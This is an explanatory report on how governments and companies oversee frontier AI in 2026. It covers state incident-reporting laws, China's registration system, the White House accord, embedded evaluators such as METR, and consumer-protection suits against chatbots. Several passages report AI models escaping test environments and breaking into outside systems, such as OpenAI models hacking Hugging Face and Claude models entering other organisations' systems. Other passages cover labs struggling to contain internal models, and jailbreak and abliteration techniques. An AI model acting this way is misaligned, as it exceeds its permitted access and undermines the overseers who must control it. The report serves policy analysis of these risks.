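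Unlike California, New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The office can charge the company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The requirement is only a little like licensing, because the filing concerns the company and not the safety of its model, and the act does not let the office refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

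California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. If the event was not reportable, he would need to find another violation, such as OpenAI failing to follow its published framework. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state will know more after its first annual summary of incidents, which is due from January 2027.

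### China's registration system

China has in practice required approval for some public generative AI services since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 services.

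China's aims differ from those of the American and European laws. Its technical standard for assessing generative AI services lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. These scores don't measure how much a model would help someone build weapons or malware, so a model could pass and still be excellent at writing exploits.

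China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch without stopping an industry from growing, but this is partly because the tests are easy to standardise. A reviewer can check a political answer in seconds, whereas Active Site's trial of biological uplift took eight weeks. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover a company that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download.

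### One incident under each law

Heron, the invented model from the release calendar, went on sale on 29 March 2027. Suppose its developer is large enough for all three Western laws to apply. On Monday 3 May, the developer's staff discover that a customer used a jailbreak to get Heron to write *ransomware*, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. There is no sign that anyone has used the ransomware.

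Under California and New York law, the company does not have to report the jailbreak to anyone, because the customer deceived the model rather than the model deceiving its developer. The company must still follow its own framework, so if it promised to fix serious jailbreaks within a week and ignored this one, it could face a fine. In the EU, it probably has no duty to report either, because no harm has occurred.

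China's rule would be the strictest at this point. If a Chinese company offered Heron at home and found a customer using it for something illegal, it would have to warn the customer or restrict or end their access. It would also have to keep records and report to the authorities. The 2023 measures set no deadline in days. Officials could order the company to correct the problem and, in a serious case, to suspend the service.

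On Thursday 6 May, the company learns that the customer used the ransomware on a hospital in Lyon. The hospital cancelled operations and a patient died. The two state laws still do not require a report, because a human planned and launched the attack.

The EU code now does, and the deadline depends on the harm:

- **8 May** if the hospital's services suffered serious and irreversible disruption.
- **11 May** for a serious cybersecurity breach.
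- **16 May** for the death.

A careful company would report by 8 May, because it may not know by then how long the disruption will last. It would then have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission could demand documents and test Heron. If it found a serious risk at EU level, it could require the company to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

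New York and California would require the company to report the attack if Heron had acted by itself after a single instruction from the customer, attacking dozens of hospitals and causing more than $1 billion in damage. That would be a critical safety incident, which the company would have to report to New York within 72 hours, by 9 May, and to California within 15 days, by 21 May. If patients were still in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable agency.

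Under these laws, neither state could order the company to switch Heron off. California's emergency office could pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and the Attorney General could sue over a missed deadline. New York's office could also share the report and later write rules requiring more information. Only the company, or a government using some other legal power, could stop the model.

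### California's attempts to strengthen its law

Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

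California published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes four main changes. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

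Most of these proposals would require legislation. They would bring back much of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right about reporting, but a stricter reporting law alone would not have kept the models inside their test environment.

### The federal contest

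On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also put some states at risk of losing certain federal broadband money. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

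The order could not cancel SB 53, because *preemption*, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration can still argue in court that a state law burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak against their will. SB 53 would probably be easier to defend against the speech argument than a law requiring companies to state opinions, because it mostly requires facts about safety.

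Three proposals in Congress deal with frontier models, and none had become law by early December 2026:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was still a discussion draft in July, which means that its authors were circulating a text before introducing it. The Congressional Research Service describes it as setting out transparency and assessment frameworks, along with security testing for frontier models.
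- The Frontier Act was introduced in the summer. The Center for American Progress calls it an early attempt to address some of the gaps in federal oversight.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced at about the same time, belongs to the effort to create an emergency shutdown power.

The main argument for replacing state law is that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. The CCIA, a technology industry association, objected to differences between California's law and New York's original bill, including their casualty thresholds. The March amendments removed that difference but kept the 72-hour deadline. A developer can comply with two deadlines by meeting the shorter one. It would have much more trouble if one state required a test that another forbade, but the three laws contain no such conflict.

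National security is a better reason for a federal law. Arnold and Llerena note that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to deal with it. An emergency office in Sacramento cannot easily judge whether a model would help a foreign intelligence service, while the NSA can. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also prefers federal regulation and does not regret opposing SB 1047.

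Some opponents object to the duties themselves, whoever imposes them. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and burden companies. SB 53 partly addresses these concerns by allowing redactions and keeping incident reports out of public records. The burden also falls mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

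Defenders of state law reply that no comprehensive federal law exists to replace it. Newsom made this argument when he signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Ziosi and co-authors add that California's experience can provide evidence for a federal law. Some conservatives also support this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

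California and New York can both accept a report made under a federal rule instead of one required by state law if the federal rule is at least as strict, although New York would still require a copy. The August framework is very unlikely to qualify because it is secret and reportedly has no process for publicly reporting incidents.

A federal law could improve on SB 53 by requiring reports before anyone is hurt, covering help with malware, and giving investigators the power to demand records. If Congress passed such a law, there would be little reason to keep three state versions. But a law that cancelled the state duties and left federal review voluntary would remove the only binding American rules written specifically for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

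## Supervising developers by agreement

The federal government has no law like California's, so it relies mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies will check their own models, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily let outside researchers work inside their companies. The main power these outside auditors and researchers have is to publish what they find.

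### The accord and its four layers

The accord followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Some technology executives had also suggested slowing frontier development.

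Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign, although the Washington Examiner had listed it in May among the companies that would let CAISI test their models before release.

Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social. The accord was therefore public from the start, unlike the August testing framework, which the signers of the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* had asked him to release earlier that month. The fullest account of its wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers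 of control:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking |
| Internal checks | An internal team with real authority | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended |
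| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from staff and auditors, and make sure that someone fixes any problems |

Suppose an engineer turns off a filter for biology questions because it blocks too many harmless ones. The company's monitoring should show the change. If managers ignore the change because they are about to launch a product, the internal team should object. If nobody listens to that team, the auditor or the directors may still find out. Banks supervise financial risk in a similar way, so that a trader's bad bet has to get past several people who gain nothing from it.

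The board layer could matter most. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who heard directly from the safety staff might have taken the warnings more seriously than the executives did. But directors also have to think about money, and delaying a model may conflict with the plan that investors paid for. In a leaked prospectus that Basu mentions, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

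### What the accord leaves out

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company designs a filter to block 60% of dangerous biology requests and the auditor finds that it does, the filter passes, even though an attacker who kept trying would soon get through.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The accord sets no minimum for such filters, but the companies could set one at those meetings.

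The accord also had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The White House published some on 3 December, more than two months later, as Stan reported. The accord still has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If one of the six never hired an auditor, the government could not fine it for breaking the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a company that falsely advertised its compliance, but probably not one that openly withdrew.

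The accord also gives nobody a new power to stop a release. Directors can already do so because they control the company, but the accord does not require them to hold a model back until the problems are fixed. The auditor reports to the directors, and none of the four layers requires anyone to pass the findings to the government or the public. If an auditor found a serious jailbreak the day before a launch and told the board, the launch could still go ahead.

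Participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who was again advising Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the signatories accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering doing so.

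### The new name and the task force

Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on the same day. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, reports, websites and other official documents, but puts no duties on developers. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

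"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order defines it far more broadly, to include everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Federal law uses that term for machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, which includes email spam filters.

The order's request for a new legal definition is the part that could affect developers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one, so the draft was due on 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition close to the usual meaning of "superintelligence", some federal AI laws might stop applying to less capable systems. If it kept the current definition under a new name, little would change. Wiley also warns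 that federal terms could drift away from those in state laws and international standards, which would be a nuisance for companies that must comply with all of them. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and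 AI companies, among others.

Trump told the task force to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. These goals will sometimes conflict, for example when a strong model needs another month of testing. The task force has no new legal powers over companies, so its influence depends on its members' own agencies. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and Clayton oversees the intelligence community, including the NSA. The task force could be useful if it gets agencies to share what they know about a model, but it does not fill the gap in enforcement.

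### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord calls for an outside auditor but does not specify how much the auditor should see. Two arrangements announced in the following weeks show what outside supervision can involve.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a research non-profit, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models.

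| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within the scope each has agreed with OpenAI |
| What they can publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own reports |
| What the company can do to a report | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

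Broad access is useful because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. An outside tester sees only a model's answers, while someone with an employee's access might come across an engineer's complaint that the monitoring software misses half of what it should catch. An agreed scope makes such discoveries less likely, although OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

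Both companies have legitimate reasons to want redactions. A report might describe a working jailbreak, a customer's data or a training method that competitors would like to copy. But a company could also remove the most embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. A right to delay the report could be almost as harmful, since a warning that appears a month after a launch can't affect the decision to launch.

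Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. They are there because Anthropic invited them, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners, who work for a government agency that can demand documents and penalise the bank.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. In the report, Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The review came five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had presumably done much of the work under earlier arrangements.

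METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

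METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards may also be safe, but reassurance based on a missing ability ends when a successor gains that ability. A regulator who read only that METR agreed would not know which reason applied.

The review also shows the value of seeing confidential material. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without publishing the examples.

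METR's review concerned models that act against their developer's wishes, so it did not measure how well Anthropic stops customers from getting help with weapons. The two problems overlap because a company needs good monitoring to catch either a malicious customer or a model that starts hacking by itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

METR's reassurance may already be out of date. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

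Executive Order 14409 is poorly designed for models used only inside the company that built them, because its review dates depend on a planned release. If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the release calendar, decided not to sell it and had its engineers use it to design the next model, the 30-day review would never start. The company could still ask the NSA whether Heron is a covered frontier model, but the order gives it no reason to do so.

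Keeping a model internal prevents some harm, because a novice who wants to make a biological weapon cannot use a model that only a few hundred engineers can reach. But a spy could still steal the weights, a disloyal employee could misuse the model, or the model could break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July. The company might also run the model with fewer safeguards than a public product would have. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which would leave its strongest models inside the company for longer.

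A stricter review of releases could give companies another reason to keep their best models to themselves. Officials could avoid this by starting the review when a developer first lets its own staff use a model for real work. But developers produce many internal versions, and a small team at the NSA could not test them all. A threshold score on a quick hacking test would help the team choose which versions to review.

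Other arrangements partly cover these models. Large developers already send California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The White House accord applies during "training and deployment", so its controls should begin well before a release. It is unclear, however, whether using a finished model inside the company counts as deployment. Evaluators with employee-like access are probably best placed to notice a dangerous internal model. They can warn the public, subject to redactions, but they cannot make the company switch the model off.

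### The Paris Call

The accord's closest international counterpart is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

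Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the American one, while Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere signed only the Paris Call. The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call. In September, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, which probably explains why the United States did not sign.

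The Paris text deals with internal models more directly than the White House accord does. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". They also acknowledge the risk from *abliteration*, a technique for removing an open-weight model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The accord's four layers do not mention open-weight models. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them.

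Many of these promises have loopholes. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the companies may be the ones who decide when that is. The Next Web pointed out that the Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. But it commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. It therefore leaves more room for law than Trump's idea of self-policing.

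### Agreement or statute

Agreements take effect faster than laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect more than a year later. Anthropic announced METR's new access 16 days after the White House accord, and OpenAI had agreements with four assessors about a month after that. The companies may have been negotiating before September, so the accord may not be the only cause. Still, a legislature probably would not have arranged the same access in one autumn.

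The companies also know things legislators don't, such as which tests have become too easy for a new model. They can change a voluntary standard at their next meeting, while a number in a statute, such as California's compute threshold, may go unchanged for years. A company may also show an invited evaluator more than it would show an inspector who could fine it. The Atlantic Council had a similar fear about CAISI.

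The main argument against relying on agreements is that companies can drop them when they become expensive. Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. According to The Next Web, the organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. They had a point, because a company will most want to break a promise to pause when the promise applies.

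Competition makes such a promise hard to keep. A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff to competitors, which may develop the dangerous capability anyway. A joint agreement could solve this problem if all the leading developers promised to stop under the same conditions. The White House accord brought several of them together but contains no such conditions. A pact among competitors to hold back products could also raise antitrust questions, which Congress could settle with a law.

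Companies also choose their own evaluators under these arrangements. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company never threatens it. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. METR severely criticised Anthropic's report in October, and OpenAI still announced METR as an assessor the next month. But METR now works inside both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this job. If METR is wrong about how to detect a dangerous model, it could make the same mistake at both companies.

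An agreement can also take the place of a stronger law. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the shorter review period in the June order the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. The accord could also help the industry avoid heavier oversight if members of Congress decide that the companies have already dealt with the problem. Its clause about future legislation makes that less likely, but nobody is required to act on the clause.

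Laws do not automatically make a company's promises permanent either. California lets a company abandon a promise in its safety framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A law could instead require every large developer to give an approved evaluator broad access, make it illegal to mislead the evaluator, and let a regulator decide whether the company may end the arrangement. The evaluator could still choose the tests and change them as models improve. Illinois has adopted part of this approach by requiring independent audits.

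## How governments police everyday consumer harms

A chatbot could pass every review of its hacking ability and still tell a patient to take the wrong dose. American governments deal with such harms mainly through consumer protection and liability law, which is much older than AI. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated Anthropic and OpenAI under this law, and at least ten states sued chatbot companies.

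### How common the harms are

Most published figures on these harms come from complaints, surveys or lawsuits. They help find problems but rarely show how often AI caused them. Experiments can show this better, but there are few, and they usually test older models.

**Fraud and impersonation.** Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024, including $2.95 billion lost to scammers who posed as someone else, such as a bank or a relative. The total leaves out victims who never complained, and it does not show how many scammers used AI. Heiding and colleagues (2024) measured part of what AI adds by sending deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got emails that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic scam email. AI may therefore do most of its damage by lowering the cost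 of skilled fraud.

**Privacy loss.** OpenAI reported that a software bug in March 2023 may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. That figure covers only one accident, and outsiders have no good way to count how often private chats leak or companies use them in ways customers did not expect.

**Bad medical and financial advice.** In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever methods they normally would. Participants often left out important details or misread the answers, so testing the models alone would have missed most of the problem. The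 models dated from 2024, and current ones may do better.

Lawsuits show how serious a bad answer might be. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. There is less evidence about financial advice. Several states accuse ChatGPT of giving poor tax advice, but their accusations don't show how often it does so.

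**Sexual deepfakes.** In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection group, about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a fake nude image of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. The group counted some images of people in swimwear and did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented, so its estimate is better evidence of how fast one product can make such images than of the number of victims.

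**Psychological harm.** In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that came to

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

This measures how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT. Some of them may have been helped, and many would have been suicidal even if they had never used it.

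Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Participants who chatted more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Experimental evidence about minors is even scarcer, for ethical reasons. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, so many could be affected, though this figure doesn't measure how many were hurt.

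The court cases are more alarming but far fewer. Frances and Pierre (2026) count at least ten known suits against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies by the end of 2025. They involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. A court has to decide whether the chatbot contributed to each death, and the number of suits depends partly on how many families find a lawyer.

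### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for children while its own tests show otherwise, the FTC does not have to prove that a child was hurt.

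A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Suppose an invented app called Pip offers AI companions to teenagers. Its engineers have built a filter that recognises talk of suicide and shows the number of a crisis line. Managers turn it off because teenagers who see the number chat less. The FTC would work through the test as follows:

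1. **Identify the practice.** The FTC would challenge the decision to run Pip without a filter that the company already had. This is easier to prove than a claim about one bad answer, because the decision affected every user.
2. **Show substantial injury.** Hurt feelings are usually not enough, but serious harm to a few people can be. Suppose Pip's own trial found that 9% of teenagers in crisis called the line with the filter on, and 2% with it off. That would be good evidence that turning it off was likely to cause serious injury.
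3. **Ask whether users could have avoided it.** A 15-year-old cannot turn on a filter that she has never heard of, and her parents do not know about it either. The company would have a better defence if it had told parents and given them a switch.
4. **Weigh the benefits.** Without the filter, teenagers get fewer interruptions, including some false alarms. That is a real benefit, but a small one compared with seven more calls for every 100 teenagers in crisis. Pip's lost advertising revenue would count for little unless the loss made the app worse or more expensive for its users.

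Pip would probably lose, but the result would be much less certain if no good filter existed, or if the only one available interrupted half of all conversations about sad songs.

The FTC can order a company to stop, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek penalties for each breach. Many companies settle by accepting an order that lasts 20 years.

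States can often ask for penalties straight away. Florida's suit against OpenAI seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled Floridians as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the largest fine for one violation of California's frontier AI law. Judges rarely award the maximum, and the parties would have a major dispute over how to count violations.

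### Product liability

People who have been hurt can also sue for damages. Under *negligence* law, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, even if the company was careful. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing error or a missing warning. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses *Shamblin v. OpenAI* to explain how lawyers apply these theories to chatbots. The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model for a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide.

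Before applying strict liability, a court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The most detailed answer comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using the company's app, Character.AI. In a May 2025 order quoted in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is therefore much easier to challenge under strict liability than a character's gloomy view of life. But many claims will involve both design and expression, because a company can design a chatbot to agree with whatever its users express.

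Chatbot companies might also defend themselves on free speech grounds. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Companies might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the answers. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

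Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A teenager who dies after months of talking to a chatbot may also have had depression or trouble at school, and the family must show that the chatbot made a difference. The logs can help, because a chatbot, unlike most influences on a person's life, leaves a complete transcript.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. When the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR, which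 evaluates both companies' models.

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI *civil investigative demands*, a kind of subpoena an agency can issue before deciding whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

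Neither company responded to Walker's questions in September. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. It also expected to continue to face more government scrutiny than its competitors. The demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic began pitching the listing to investors. The timing at least looked bad, although the FTC may have had good reasons for it.

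The inquiry matters for weapons and malware because the FTC can get a court to enforce its demands, a power that neither the June order nor the White House accord gives officials. The FTC can ask for engineers' internal emails about a failed test and compare them with the company's advertisements. A company that advertised its safety tests and then skipped them could face a deception case.

The law fits some safety incidents better than others. The obvious victim of the July attack was another AI company, but the FTC would have to show that consumers were hurt or likely to be. It could point to people whose data was at risk. It would find it much harder to treat a model's skill at designing pathogens as a consumer injury before anyone had used that skill. Deception cases also give developers a reason to promise little, and so do California's binding safety frameworks.

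FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should not sell unsafe AI systems. He has also accused AI companies of frightening Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. He may believe both, since a company can exaggerate distant dangers and still mislead people about its current product. But Ferguson also helps lead the president's AI task force, so companies under investigation may wonder whether a policy disagreement could affect their case.

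State officials have taken the same approach. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used consumer law to subpoena OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, an incident that California had decided was not reportable under SB 53.

### Companion chatbots and California's SB 243

Consumer law is vague about what chatbot companies must do, so some states have written specific rules for *companion chatbots*, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. It could cover a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, because its definition depends on what a system can do rather than how the company advertises it.

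| Who is protected | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person | Clearly disclose that it is AI |
| All users | Run and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services |
| Users the company knows are minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break |
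| Users the company knows are minors | Take reasonable measures to stop it from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |

Under SB 243, Pip could not have turned off its crisis referrals, and nobody would have had to apply the four-step unfairness test. An injured user can sue for a court order to stop the violation, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and lawyers' fees. The fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000.

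The protections for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that avoids asking has fewer duties. Stronger age checks would close this gap, but they would also make adults hand over identity documents to talk to a chatbot, creating a new privacy risk. The three-hour reminder will probably do little for most teenagers. OpenAI says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, although a small group may use it much more.

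From July 2027, companies must report their number of crisis referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The count will be useful but easy to misread, because a company that improves its filter will report more referrals and may look worse than a competitor whose filter misses most people in crisis.

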